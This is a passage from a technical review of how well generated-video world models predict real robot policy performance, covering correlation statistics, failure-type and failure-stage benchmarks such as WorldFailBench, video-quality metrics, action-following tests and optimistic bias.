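RoboWorld's main result is strong even at the lower end. The difference between Runway's 0.95 and RoboWorld's 0.901 for plain success rates could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also report that on a subset of their policies, Runway's model reached 0.986, compared with 0.98 for PolaRiS, which reconstructs scenes in a physics simulator. With eight policies or fewer, a gap of 0.006 is not meaningful. The Veo correlation for changed scenes provides almost no statistical evidence, although the order of the four changes was correct.

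Papers often give a p-value instead, such as p = 0.002 for the correlation of 0.901. That is only evidence that the correlation isn't zero, which is far from enough to decide whether to trust an evaluator.

The intervals are also too narrow, because Fisher's formula treats the policies as independent draws from a larger population. Several policies on the leaderboard share a base model or training data, so eight of them provide less information than eight unrelated ones would.

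### Easy comparisons and hard ones

An evaluator gets a high correlation more easily if the policies differ a lot. Suppose its predicted success rates are off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation then depends on how widely the policies' real success rates are spread:

| Standard deviation of real rates | Correlation | Chance of ordering two policies correctly if they differ by that much |
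|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.95 | 98% |
| 10 points | 0.71 | 76% |
| 5 points | 0.45 | 64% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in all three rows. If a developer's last ten checkpoints are within a few points of each other, the bottom row describes their case, even if the paper reports the correlation from the top row. Including early checkpoints, as Wang and colleagues did, widens the spread because a policy with little training usually fails at almost everything.

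Two extreme policies can make an evaluator look accurate even if it ranks the rest badly. Suppose eight policies have real success rates of 10, 45, 47, 49, 51, 53, 55 and 90 per cent. An evaluator that scores the best and worst exactly right but gives the other six their rates in reverse order has a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and an MMRV of 0.06, which both look fine, but a Spearman correlation of 0.17. Runway's result has a mild form of this weakness, since its errors are all in the middle of the ranking. RoboWorld's Spearman correlation of 0.970 rules out this weakness, so it is a better reason to take the result seriously than the Pearson correlation of 0.989.

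Averaging over tasks also raises the correlation, because it reduces noise. With about 520 rollouts per policy, RoboWorld's averages have a standard error of about 2 points if they are treated as success rates. WorldGym's test has only 10 generated attempts for each combination of policy and task. If the real rates also come from 10 trials each, and the true rates average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 points, even a flawless evaluator would reach a correlation of only about 0.85 over those combinations. If the 0.78 was calculated this way, it may be a better result than it looks, and it can't be compared with 0.989.

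Averaging scores across tasks hides errors on single tasks. Suppose policy A completes 80 per cent of stacking attempts and 20 per cent of folding attempts, while policy B completes 50 and 40 per cent. Their averages are 50 and 45 per cent. An evaluator that predicts 50 per cent for A and 45 per cent for B on both tasks gets the averages exactly right, but someone using it to choose a policy for folding laundry would pick A, even though B is better at folding.

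An experiment by Jeon and colleagues suggests how much of a leaderboard correlation can come from overall policy quality. They used an image-editing model to move 175 RoboArena starting scenes to places such as a spacecraft cabin, a mine tunnel and an operating room, and kept 746 usable images. Scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. Jeon and colleagues conclude that RoboWorld could test policies for such places before deployment. But the real trials on the leaderboard took place in ordinary surroundings, so the result shows that policies that do well there also do well in generated versions of unusual places, not that they would do well in the real ones. A more informative test would look for a policy that fails only in certain conditions, such as poor light or a tight space.

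### Developers grading their own evaluators

In every study in the table, the researchers tested a world model they had built or adapted themselves, and they also chose the judge, prompt, tasks and scoring method. Jeon and colleagues tried two judges and two scoring methods, which gave four correlations from 0.876 to 0.989, and their main result is the highest. This may be a coincidence, since there were independent reasons for the rubric. But if developers pick a rubric because it improves agreement on eight policies, the reported correlation will overstate the agreement on new policies.

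Evaluators may also be most accurate on the policies used to develop them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. This concern applies most clearly to WorldEval, for which Li and colleagues also report a strong correlation, because its video model trains on internal signals from the policies it then scores.

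Tests by outsiders are rarer than developers' own tests and tend to give worse results. Ctrl-World did badly in two tests by developers of rival systems. PiL-World found that it far underestimated success at block stacking. Mem-World reported a correlation 14.5 per cent higher than Ctrl-World's, so Ctrl-World's can't have been above about 0.87, since no correlation can exceed 1. Rival developers have an incentive to find low scores for Ctrl-World, but WorldFailBench, which compares several world models, also found much lower correlations than most developers report.

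Developers could settle much of this by publishing their predicted scores before the real trials begin, for policies that were not used to develop the world model or the judge's prompt. They could also compare the evaluator with a simple baseline, ranking the eight leaderboard policies by release date. Newer policies tend to be better, so that ranking would probably correlate with real scores too, and an evaluator ought to beat it.

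## Do generated attempts fail in the same way as real ones?

In the GigaWorld-1 paper, Ma and colleagues want an evaluator to preserve the risk profile of policies as well as their ranking and success rates, but they mainly measure agreement on success rates, as does most of this literature. Evidence about the failures themselves has mostly come from single cases. For example, Jeon and colleagues found that RoboWorld reproduced one policy's mistake of reaching for the wrong object.

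*WorldFailBench* tests this on a larger scale. It asks whether seven world models show the right kind of failure, at the right stage of the task, and under the right conditions. The models are Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict 2.5, BWM, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0, A2World and DW05. The benchmark's developers compared them with two physics simulators and one physical robot:

| Reference environment | Robot | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference attempts |
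|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | Simulated, two arms | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
| LIBERO | Simulated, one arm | 10 | 3 | 1,500 |
| G1 | Physical humanoid | 2 | 4 | 400 |

Three of the RoboTwin policies are the same VLA, π0.5, trained on 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the data. The other two are LingBot-VLA-v2 and FastWAM. The LIBERO policies are also three versions of π0.5.

Each generated attempt started from the first image of a reference attempt and ran in closed loop. Two vision-language models judged the outcomes, agreeing on 90.1 per cent of them, and a person settled the rest. Two experts then labelled every failure, agreeing on 92 per cent of them. The developers also reran the policies in the simulators from the same starting scenes and compared the new runs with the originals. This baseline shows how well a perfect simulator would score, since a policy doesn't do exactly the same thing twice.

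The developers trained each of the seven world models for 60,000 steps on the same recordings of expert attempts. Experts seldom fail, and Tseng and colleagues found that training on successful demonstrations alone sharply lowered the correlation on hard tasks. The models might therefore do better if their training data included failures.

### The wrong kind of failure

The experts sorted failures into two types. In a *planning failure*, the robot goes for the wrong object, skips a step or does the steps in the wrong order. In an *execution failure*, it tries to do the right thing and doesn't manage it, for example by dropping a mug. For a policy π on one task, the error in the frequencies of the two types is

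$$\text{TFE}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left| f_{\text{ref}}(\pi, c) - f_{\text{wm}}(\pi, c) \right|$$

where f is the share of all attempts, successes included, that end in a failure of type c. Suppose a policy really has 10 per cent planning failures and 40 per cent execution failures, and the world model shows 30 and 20 per cent. The predicted success rate is exactly right, at 50 per cent, but the type error is 20 points.

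For the stage of a failure, the experts divided each task into steps such as reaching, grasping, moving and placing, and marked the earliest step that ruined the attempt. The stage error adds up the differences over all the steps, so it can reach 2. The developers also correlated the frequencies across the five policies, separately for each task and each type or stage, and averaged the results. They treated success rates the same way. The RoboTwin results are:

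| Evaluator | Correlation of success rates | Type error | Stage error | Correlation of stage frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, rerun | 0.942 | 6.1 points | 0.094 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 15.9 points | 0.655 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 18.4 points | 0.721 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 17.1 points | 0.633 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 21.1 points | 0.783 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 23.6 points | 0.751 | 0.045 |
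| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | −0.083 | 33.5 points | 0.817 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 22.4 points | 0.667 | −0.123 |

The type errors are hard to interpret because they also include errors in the success rate. If a world model predicts 32 points too many failures, its type error is at least 16 points even if it shows the two types in the right proportion. DW05 provides better evidence that a model can predict outcomes well but diagnose failures poorly. It is the best of the seven at predicting which policies succeed more often, but it has almost no ability to predict which policies fail at which stage. The rerun shows that stage differences between policies are real and repeatable, so a lack of differences doesn't explain DW05's poor result.

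### The wrong stage

One RoboTwin task is to line up three blocks by size. In the simulator, the FastWAM policy fails to grasp the smallest block in 66 per cent of attempts and fails at placing a block in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo's videos, those rates are 6 and 46 per cent. DreamDojo shifted the main failure from grasping to placing for all five policies, which suggests that the error comes mainly from the world model. BWM's rates for FastWAM were close to the simulator's, at 66 per cent for the grasp and 10 per cent for placing, although its stage correlation over all tasks is near zero.

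A world model can also show a policy failing at the right stage but too often. In a LIBERO task, the robot has to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce into a basket. The three versions of π0.5 fail to grasp the soup in 18, 36 and 26 per cent of attempts. In DreamDojo, they fail there in 100, 100 and 98 per cent of attempts, so a developer could learn almost nothing about the rest of the task.

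Stopping the video too early does not fully explain these failures. The developers gave each generated attempt 20 per cent more time than the reference attempt took. When they extended 3,500 failed RoboTwin attempts to the simulator's full time limit, only 17 succeeded.

### The wrong conditions

The third test concerns small changes in the scene that make a policy fail. The developers moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They kept pairs of neighbouring steps where the success rate changed by at least 30 points, 60 pairs in each simulator. Choosing pairs this way tends to include some where the change was large only by luck, so they kept the same pairs and measured the success rates again with new random seeds. Each world model then ran the same policy ten times at both steps in every pair.

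In one RoboTwin task, the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 has to adjust a bottle. When the bottle is turned from −60 to −80 degrees, the policy's success rate in the simulator falls from 100 per cent to 0. Four of the seven world models predicted that the success rate would rise, and one predicted no change. A2World and GE-Sim 2.0 predicted a fall of only 20 points.

Across all RoboTwin pairs, the best world model for each kind of change got the direction right 68.5 per cent of the time for position, 59.0 per cent for orientation and 75.8 per cent for size. The worst result was BWM's 25.6 per cent on orientation. Predicting no change counts as wrong, so guessing would not necessarily score 50 per cent. The rerun simulator scored between 95 and 100 per cent. Ctrl-World was the best model on size but got only 35.9 per cent on orientation, so a model that does well on one kind of change may do poorly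 on another.

The developers also report that predictions understated the size of the change in 95.2 per cent of the 420 comparisons. This is partly a result of the test's design. When the true success rate falls from 100 per cent to 0, no prediction can overstate the fall, so any error in its size is an understatement. The average errors are more informative, ranging from 46 to 72 points depending on the model and the kind of change.

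On LIBERO, the world models correctly predicted the direction of a change in success rate in at most 17.5 per cent of cases. Many of them seem to have predicted the same success rate before and after the change. For example, turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees lowered one policy's success rate from 100 to 70 per cent, but DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim 2.0 predicted 0 per cent at both angles.

These results are much worse than the Gemini Robotics Team's, whose evaluator correctly ordered four changes by how much they hurt a policy's performance. But the Gemini team averaged over many scenes and compared changes as different as a plush toy and an unfamiliar object. *WorldFailBench* tests changes to one object in one scene, such as moving it by 2 or 4 centimetres or turning it by 10 or 20 degrees.

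### A physical humanoid

On the G1, the tasks were sweeping trash into a dustpan and putting clothes in a basket, with four versions of a policy for each. Real success rates ranged from 28 to 65 per cent on sweeping and from 28 to 78 per cent on clothes. The developers didn't run the scene-change test or a rerun baseline here, and they didn't report a correlation of success rates.

The frequency errors were often smaller than on RoboTwin. Average type errors ranged from 9.2 points for GE-Sim 2.0 to 23.6 for Cosmos-Predict 2.5, and average stage errors from 0.34 for A2World to 0.83 for Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Without a rerun, there is no way to tell how much of this error comes from the robot's own variation. The stage errors aren't directly comparable with those on RoboTwin, because the G1 tasks have only four stages each and some RoboTwin tasks have twelve.

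The correlations depended heavily on the task. A2World had the highest correlations on sweeping, 0.51 for failure types and 0.47 for stages, but −0.21 and 0.05 on clothes. With four policies, a single correlation must exceed 0.95 to be distinguishable from chance, so these results can't establish which world model is best. They do give developers reason not to trust a world model's diagnoses on one task after checking it only on another.

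### Why other studies report 0.99

Several of the same world models have excellent published scores. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations for three of them, using five policies from the WorldArena benchmark and RoboTwin as the reference. *DreamDojo* (2026) and *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) report their own comparisons with real robots.

| World model | Published agreement | Test | *WorldFailBench*, RoboTwin |
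|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | r = 0.986 | WorldArena policies in RoboTwin | 0.173 |
| BWM | r = 0.978 | WorldArena policies in RoboTwin | 0.039 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | r = 0.483 | WorldArena policies in RoboTwin | −0.083 |
| DreamDojo | r = 0.995 | Real robot packing fruit, 20 scenes | −0.307 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | Success rates within 1 point | Real robot, six two-arm tasks | 0.260 |

The use of physics simulators isn't the main cause, although matching a simulator isn't the same as matching a real robot. The WorldArena test also uses RoboTwin. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO as the reference for its own world model and found a correlation of 0.99 over eight policies, with an average error of 2.8 points in the success rate.

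Chance is not the main cause either. Each success rate in *WorldFailBench* comes from 50 attempts, so the standard error is about 7 points for a policy that succeeds half the time. But the rerun simulator had the same number of attempts and still reached 0.942.

The policies might be too similar, since three of the five on RoboTwin are versions of π0.5. But being related doesn't in itself lower a correlation if the policies' success rates are far enough apart. The policies in *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) are all π0.5, trained on 10 to 100 per cent of the data. The eight policies that Davies and colleagues tested also share one design, yet their success rates ran from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent. The rerun in *WorldFailBench* shows that the differences between its policies are repeatable, but not that they are large. The developers could test this explanation by recomputing the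 correlations for only those tasks where the policies differ by, say, 20 points or more. The G1 results suggest that similarity isn't the full explanation, because those policies differ widely and the models still did poorly on stages.

A more promising explanation is that *WorldFailBench* calculates its correlations within one task at a time, while most high correlations compare averages over many tasks. Averaging helps an evaluator that detects a policy's general ability but not its particular strengths. Suppose the task-by-task deviations in the real and predicted rates are unrelated to each other, and equally large relative to the differences in general ability. Then a within-task correlation r becomes

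$$r_K = \frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\,r}$$

after averaging over K tasks. This is the Spearman–Brown formula from the theory of psychological tests. Over 20 tasks, Ctrl-World's 0.173 would become 0.81. That is within reach of its published 0.986, because with five policies the 95 per cent interval around 0.986 starts at about 0.80. BWM's 0.039 would only become 0.45, which is a long way from 0.978, and averaging offers no obvious rescue for DreamDojo's negative correlation. So this explains part of the gap at most. The developers could check it directly by averaging each policy's success rates over the 20 tasks and calculating the correlation again from the same attempts.

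Some correlations within a single task are high. DreamDojo's 0.995 comes from one task, and Wang and colleagues' Interactive World Simulator reached 0.85 to 0.99 on individual tasks. Both evaluations used partial credit, which provides more information per attempt than recording only success or failure. DreamDojo's score, for example, is the share of five pieces of fruit that the robot put in a bag.

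Some other high scores come from easier tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates for six RoboArena policies, and *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.937 on RoboTwin. In both, the world model replays the policy's recorded actions. If the real gripper missed a cup and the policy reached for it again, the recording includes the second reach, which shows that the first one failed. *DreamTrue* also pools 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, so its correlation partly reflects how well the world model separates hard tasks from easy ones. In *WorldFailBench*, the policy has to react to the generated images, and no task is compared with another.

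### What a wrong diagnosis does to a developer

A developer with the right ranking of checkpoints can still choose the best one, but generated failures can mislead them about how to improve it. FastWAM's generated failures in DreamDojo would lead a team to record more demonstrations of placing blocks. Even if that training removed every placing failure, it would turn at most 16 in 100 real attempts into successes, because in 66 of them the robot never grasps the smallest block.

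The type of failure matters because different failures need different fixes. In an example from *WorldFailBench*, a robot collecting clothes grasps a cloth and drops it, while the generated robot tries to pick up the basket. Dropping the cloth calls for work on grip or more practice with fabric, whereas reaching for the basket suggests that the policy misunderstood the instruction. The Gemini team's videos show an arm moving toward a banana when told to fetch a brush. They are useful for choosing new training data only if the real arm makes the same mistake. Even DW05, the best of the seven at matching planning failures, had a correlation of only 0.46 with the simulator on how often different policies make them.

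If generated failures differ from real ones, generated video loses one of its advantages over fitted Q evaluation, which is showing how a policy fails. The developer is left with only a score, and the videos may mislead because they look like evidence.

A few real attempts can often show whether the diagnosis is right. Three-quarters of FastWAM's failures in the block task happen at the same grasp, so if a developer watched ten failures, there is about a 90% chance that at least six would be at that grasp. Finding the conditions under which a policy breaks down takes far more work. *WorldFailBench* needed ten attempts at every step of every scan, and a world model that misses the bottle's last 20 degrees doesn't help a developer decide where to look.

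## Does a more realistic video make a better test?

Checking a world model against real robots takes hundreds of trials, so developers would like to recognise a good evaluator from its video alone. Automatic measures of sharpness, stability and realism already exist and need only computing time. The evidence so far suggests that these measures can identify world models whose video degrades badly, but that among models with reasonably clean video, they are a poor guide to which one ranks policies correctly.

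Ma and colleagues ran the largest study of this question while developing GigaWorld-1. Their benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 paired trajectories from eight real-robot tasks. People steered the robot in about half of them. The rest come from saved versions of GigaAI's policy, GigaBrain, which sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The world models came from a contest with more than 100 teams at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. The human scores are based on 324,000 segments generated by these models and range from 0 (wrong outcome, broken video) to 3 (right outcome, clean video).

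### Which measures track the human score

Ma and colleagues also scored the entries with automatic measures from WorldArena, a benchmark by Shang and colleagues. WorldArena rates how a world model's video looks separately from how useful the model is for robot tasks. The table shows how some of the measures correlated with the human score across the entries.

| Measure | What it checks | Correlation with human score |
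|---|---|---|
| Subject Consistency | Objects keep their appearance from frame to frame | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | Depth, lighting and overlap look right to a vision-language model | 0.86 |
| Instruction Following | A vision-language model finds the requested action and object | 0.84 |
| Semantic Alignment | Written descriptions of the generated and real videos match | 0.11 |
| Interaction Quality | Contact and force look right to a vision-language model | −0.11 |
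| Photometric Consistency | Textures stay stable from frame to frame | −0.42 |
| Background Consistency | The surroundings stay the same | −0.45 |

A developer who picked the entry with the steadiest background would therefore tend to pick a bad evaluator. Ma and colleagues explain this by noting that a frozen video has a perfectly steady background but ignores every action. That can't be the whole explanation, because their version of the measure already penalizes videos with little movement. Subject Consistency has the same penalty and also compares each frame with the first and the previous one, yet it is the best predictor of all. The wrist cameras might explain part of the difference, though nobody has tested this. When the arm moves, the background in a wrist view should change, so a model that moves the camera correctly could lose points.

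### Why visual fidelity came out on top

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues treat long rollouts that follow the actions as more important than short-term visual realism. But among their groups of measures, visual fidelity correlated best with the human score, averaging 0.78, compared with 0.71 for geometry and 0.59 for semantics.

Part of this comes from the scale. An attempt earns two points for the right outcome and one for clean video, so an entry's average score is

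$$S = 2C + V$$

where C is the share of attempts with the right outcome and V the share with clean video. If C and V vary equally between entries and have a correlation c with each other, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(V, S) = \frac{1 + 2c}{\sqrt{5 + 4c}}$$

With c = 0 this is 0.45, so a measure that detected clean video perfectly would have a correlation of 0.45 with the human score even if clean video had nothing to do with outcomes. For the correlation to reach 0.78, c has to be about 0.55. Entries with cleaner video probably did get more outcomes right, then, but the connection is looser than 0.78 suggests. (The point for clean video also requires the arm to follow its commands, so V isn't purely visual.)

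The length of the attempts explains much of the rest. People scored attempts of 20 to 30 chained segments, and a model can keep its video clean for that long only if objects hold their shape and stay where they belong. Realism over a few seconds is a much weaker test. Ma and colleagues had five general-purpose video models generate 40 seconds of robot video and compared each eight-second stretch with real recordings using FID, which measures how far a set of generated frames is from a set of real ones. Stable Video Diffusion, which Ctrl-World is built on, was the best of the five in the first eight seconds, at 143 against 216 to 258 for the others, but the worst in the last eight, at 419 against 261 to 317.

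### Memory, size and training data

Ma and colleagues also tested which design choices improve a world model. They added a memory to a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. The memory keeps the first frame permanently and summarises later ones at several time scales. With it, the typical pixel error was about 10 per cent of the brightness range in the first eight seconds and 13 per cent in the last eight, compared with about 19 and 21 per cent without it. The gap is already wide at the start, when there is little to remember, so memory may not be the only difference between the two models.

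Model size mattered less than the researchers expected from a "natural hypothesis". The table gives each model's average score on six automatic measures, after all the models were trained further on the same robot data.

| World model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3 | 22 billion | 0.578 |
| Wan 2.2 | 5 billion | 0.595 |
| CogVideoX | 5 billion | 0.562 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 2 billion | 0.612 |
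| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.5 billion | 0.557 |
| Wan 2.1 | 1.3 billion | 0.536 |
| GigaWorld-1, small | 1.3 billion | 0.672 |
| GigaWorld-1, large | 5 billion | 0.683 |

Cosmos-Predict 2.5's original training included robots and driving, and it beat a general-purpose model eleven times its size. Ma and colleagues conclude that prior training on physical scenes matters more than scale. That is plausible, but the evidence is mainly one model with a small lead. A cleaner comparison is within GigaWorld-1, where the larger version has nearly four times the parameters and scores only 0.011 higher.

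The advertised 14.9 per cent improvement is the lead of the larger GigaWorld-1 model over Wan 2.2 on this average. About two-thirds of that lead comes from one measure, JEPA Similarity, which compares the features that a video-recognition network extracts from generated and real videos. The average also includes Semantic Alignment, which barely tracked the human score, and omits Perspectivity and Instruction Following, which tracked it very well.

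The test of data mixtures has a more serious problem. Ma and colleagues started from GigaAI's own robot recordings and added either internet and physics videos or AgiBot, a public collection of recordings from other robots. The average over seven measures rose from 0.565 to 0.614 with the physics videos and to 0.594 with AgiBot, so they recommend the physics videos. But nearly all of that gain is in Photometric Consistency, which their own analysis had found misleading. Without it, the order reverses:

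| Training data | Average as published | Average without Photometric Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GigaAI recordings only | 0.565 | 0.619 |
| With physics videos | 0.614 | 0.612 |
| With AgiBot | 0.594 | 0.589 |

The difference between 0.619 and 0.612 is too small to show that the company's own recordings are better alone, but it removes the reason for preferring the physics videos.

None of these design tests measured how well a world model ranks policies. The closest test by Ma and colleagues compared generated and real success rates on four tasks, such as folding paper boxes, and GigaWorld-1 was closer to the real rates than three contest entries. That test compared tasks and their subtasks, and it didn't include the versions with different memory or training data. The real recordings come from several versions of GigaBrain, so a direct test may be possible. Each version of the world model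 could rank those GigaBrain policies, which would show whether the version that ranks them best also scores best on the automatic measures.

### Does the generated robot do what it was told?

A video can be sharp and stable while the arm in it goes somewhere else. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, built a test of this called WorldEcho. They run a short sequence of actions in the RoboTwin simulator to find out what really happens, then give the world model the same starting images and actions. The 1,750 sequences cover 50 tasks and include expert demonstrations and four kinds of action that an expert would not have taken:

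- expert actions from one starting scene, replayed in another,
- expert actions with small changes,
- actions chosen by a trained policy,
- feasible actions sampled from the robot's whole range.

A separate network then infers the position and angle of each gripper from the generated video. The test compares the inferred path with the true one and calculates the average error in metres, with rotation converted into distance. The inferred positions are off by about 3 millimetres even on perfect video. On 40 clips, the average error had a rank correlation of −0.83 with people's ratings of how well the motion matched, so clips with smaller errors generally got higher ratings.

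WorldEcho also checks whether the image is intact, the motion is smooth, the grippers are visible and the arms are whole. Six world models trained only on expert demonstrations had path errors 10 to 35 millimetres higher on the other four kinds of action, and 3 to 7 percentage points more of their clips failed the visual checks.

Adding non-expert actions to the training data improved all six models. In a separate test on one model, Chen, Liu and colleagues added the four kinds of non-expert action one after another, and the path error fell from 31 to 20 millimetres. The largest drop came from adding trained policies' attempts, but these were added last, which may have affected the result. Tseng and colleagues had also found policy attempts especially useful, as had 1X.

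Some measures of video quality do reflect whether a model obeys its actions. When the six expert-trained models are ranked by LPIPS and by path error, the two orders differ by a single swap of neighbours. An arm in the wrong place raises LPIPS, which uses the true frame as its reference, but a measure that looks at the generated video alone can't detect it. In one block-stacking example, DreamDojo's video had a higher image-quality score than the video from WorldSync, a model by Chen, Liu and colleagues, at 0.68 against 0.48. But its path error was 60 millimetres against 22. (They picked the example to show their model's strengths.)

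Following the actions closely is not enough either. Of the six models, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 had the smallest path error, at 19 millimetres against 27 for Ctrl-World, and it also had better LPIPS than Ctrl-World. But only 87 per cent of its clips passed the visual checks, compared with 96 per cent for Ctrl-World. If clips failed independently, about half of attempts of five chained clips would include a failed clip with Cosmos-Predict 2.5, and about a fifth with Ctrl-World. That may be why, in the *BWM* comparison, Ctrl-World's scores agreed with the same simulator far better than Cosmos-Predict 2.5's did. This explanation is tentative because the two studies trained their own copies of the models.

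### Two studies, opposite advice

Whether a model follows its actions depends partly on how it receives them, and here the two studies disagree. Ma and colleagues compared four set-ups on Wan 2.1 and scored how well the arm's path in the video matched the real one. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared nine on the larger Wan 2.2 and measured the path error. Several of the set-ups give the model drawings of the commanded movement, and the others give it the movement as numbers.

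| How the actions enter | Ma and colleagues, path match (higher is better) | Chen, Liu and colleagues, path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.158 | not tested |
| Cross-attention to the numbers | 0.162 | 30 mm |
| Drawing added inside the network (ControlNet) | 0.257 | 34 mm |
| Drawing stacked on the noisy video (channel concatenation) | 0.353 | 34 mm |
| Numbers fill an extra frame | not tested | 24 mm |
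| Numbers scale each layer's signals | not tested | 14 mm |

Ma and colleagues recommend stacking the drawing on the video, but that option had the highest error of the nine in the other study. The set-ups differ, however. GigaWorld-1 uses drawings of the gripper only for the head camera, and for the wrist cameras it uses a map of each pixel's viewing direction. The other study draws the gripper's path in every view. It also measures the path in three dimensions, whereas Ma and colleagues track a box around the arm in the image.

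The differences in the first column may also not come from the interface alone. Channel concatenation has the same scores as the finished small GigaWorld-1 on the two measures that both comparisons report, path match and Subject Consistency. ControlNet has the same scores as the model trained only on GigaAI's recordings. If these are the same models, some of the rise from 0.257 to 0.353 could come from memory and extra training data. The case for scaling the layers is currently stronger, at least for the arm's own movement, because the models in the second column share the same training and ProWorld's results also favoured scaling.

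### Matching what actions change

WorldEcho tracks the grippers, but the outcome of a task depends on the objects. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a training method, Action Effect Matching, that aims to make the whole scene respond correctly to small changes in the actions. The developers let a robot play freely with objects, add random noise to its commands, and record the noise. If a stronger push tends to move a cup farther in the recordings, it should move the cup farther by the same amount in the generated videos.

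For a feature of the noise, such as its sum over the clip, let g be its value minus its expected value. Let φ(O) be some feature of the recorded video and φ(Ô) the same feature of the generated one. The method adds this penalty, summed over all pairs of features, to the usual training loss:

$$\sum \left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[g\,\phi(O)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g\,\phi(\hat O)\bigr]}{s}\right)^2$$

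where s puts the pairs on a common scale. Suppose each extra centimetre of push moves a cup 0.8 centimetres in the recordings. A model in which it moves 0.3 centimetres has a penalty proportional to 0.5², or 0.25. If the model ignores the push, the penalty is proportional to 0.64, and if it moves the cup 0.8 centimetres the wrong way, to 2.56. Comparing average videos wouldn't catch the last error, because pushes in both directions would cancel out.

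The developers ran policies in closed loop in each world model, had people judge the videos, and calculated the correlation r between the predicted and reference success rates. The table lists r next to FVD (lower is better).

| World model | Single arm: FVD | r | Two arms: FVD | r | Simulated arm: FVD | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iVideoGPT | 1,946 | 0.15 | 3,808 | 0.16 | 1,314 | 0.33 |
| CoCo | 1,676 | 0.21 | 3,959 | 0.23 | 1,331 | 0.13 |
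| Ctrl-World | 1,141 | 0.24 | 396 | 0.40 | 196 | 0.31 |
| Cosmos 3 | 910 | 0.43 | 333 | 0.30 | 562 | 0.09 |
| Cosmos 3 with Action Effect Matching | 744 | 0.58 | 257 | 0.69 | 540 | 0.33 |
| DreamDojo | 807 | 0.47 | 183 | 0.33 | 108 | 0.45 |
| DreamDojo with Action Effect Matching | 622 | 0.79 | 188 | 0.49 | 93 | 0.69 |

Without the new method, the five models ranked in the same order by FVD and by r on the single arm. The relationship was weaker on the other two robots, where the rank correlations between video quality and r were 0.6 and 0.5. On the simulated arm, iVideoGPT had very poor video but a higher r than Ctrl-World or Cosmos 3. On the two-armed robot, Ctrl-World had the highest r but only the third-best video.

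In some cases, training with Action Effect Matching changed r much more than it changed FVD. DreamDojo's FVD on two arms got slightly worse, from 183 to 188, while r rose from 0.33 to 0.49. On the simulated arm, Cosmos 3's FVD improved by 4 per cent, while r rose from 0.09 to 0.33. These cases are better evidence than comparisons between unrelated models, because the model, recordings and training schedule stayed the same and only the extra penalty changed.

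The correlations are very uncertain. For each robot, the developers used four checkpoints on two tasks, with 12 attempts each, so a single success rate can have a standard error of 14 percentage points. If r comes from eight such points, the 95 per cent interval around DreamDojo's 0.79 runs from 0.19 to 0.96, and the interval around its earlier 0.47 runs from −0.35 to 0.88. r rose in all six combinations of model and robot, which makes the result more convincing, but these are not six independent tests because the two models share the same reference trials on each robot.

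## Why do generated attempts succeed too often?

When a world model shows a missed grasp as a lift, the evaluator records a success that the real robot would not have had. This tendency to predict success for actions that fail in the reference environment is called *optimistic bias*. It inflates the scores of weak policies most, because they have more failures that the model can show as successes.

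*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *failure insensitivity* for a separate fault, in which a model's predictions don't distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail in the same starting scene. Such a model isn't necessarily optimistic, since it could also predict failure for everything.

### Measuring the two faults

Some world models output a *value*, a number that estimates how likely the task is to succeed. Take N starting situations $x_i$, each with an action sequence $a_i^+$ that really succeeds and another, $a_i^-$, that really fails. *Value optimism* is the share of failing sequences that get a value V above 0.5:

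$$\text{value optimism} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[V(x_i, a_i^-) > 0.5\bigr]$$

The *success-failure gap* is how much higher the value is, on average, for the sequences that succeed:

$$\Delta_{\text{SF}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[V(x_i, a_i^+) - V(x_i, a_i^-)\bigr]$$

Three hypothetical models show why both numbers are necessary. Each model gives one value to all successes and one value to all failures.

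| Model | Value of successes | Value of failures | Value optimism | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.3 |

Model B has no optimism but is useless. Model C is as optimistic as model A, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would make all its verdicts correct.

### Tests with altered actions

Xu and colleagues produced failing actions by altering 56 successful demonstrations from the LIBERO simulator. They changed the actions in six ways, such as opening the gripper early or tilting the wrist, at five strengths each. They then ran all 1,680 altered sequences in the simulator, and 484 failed.

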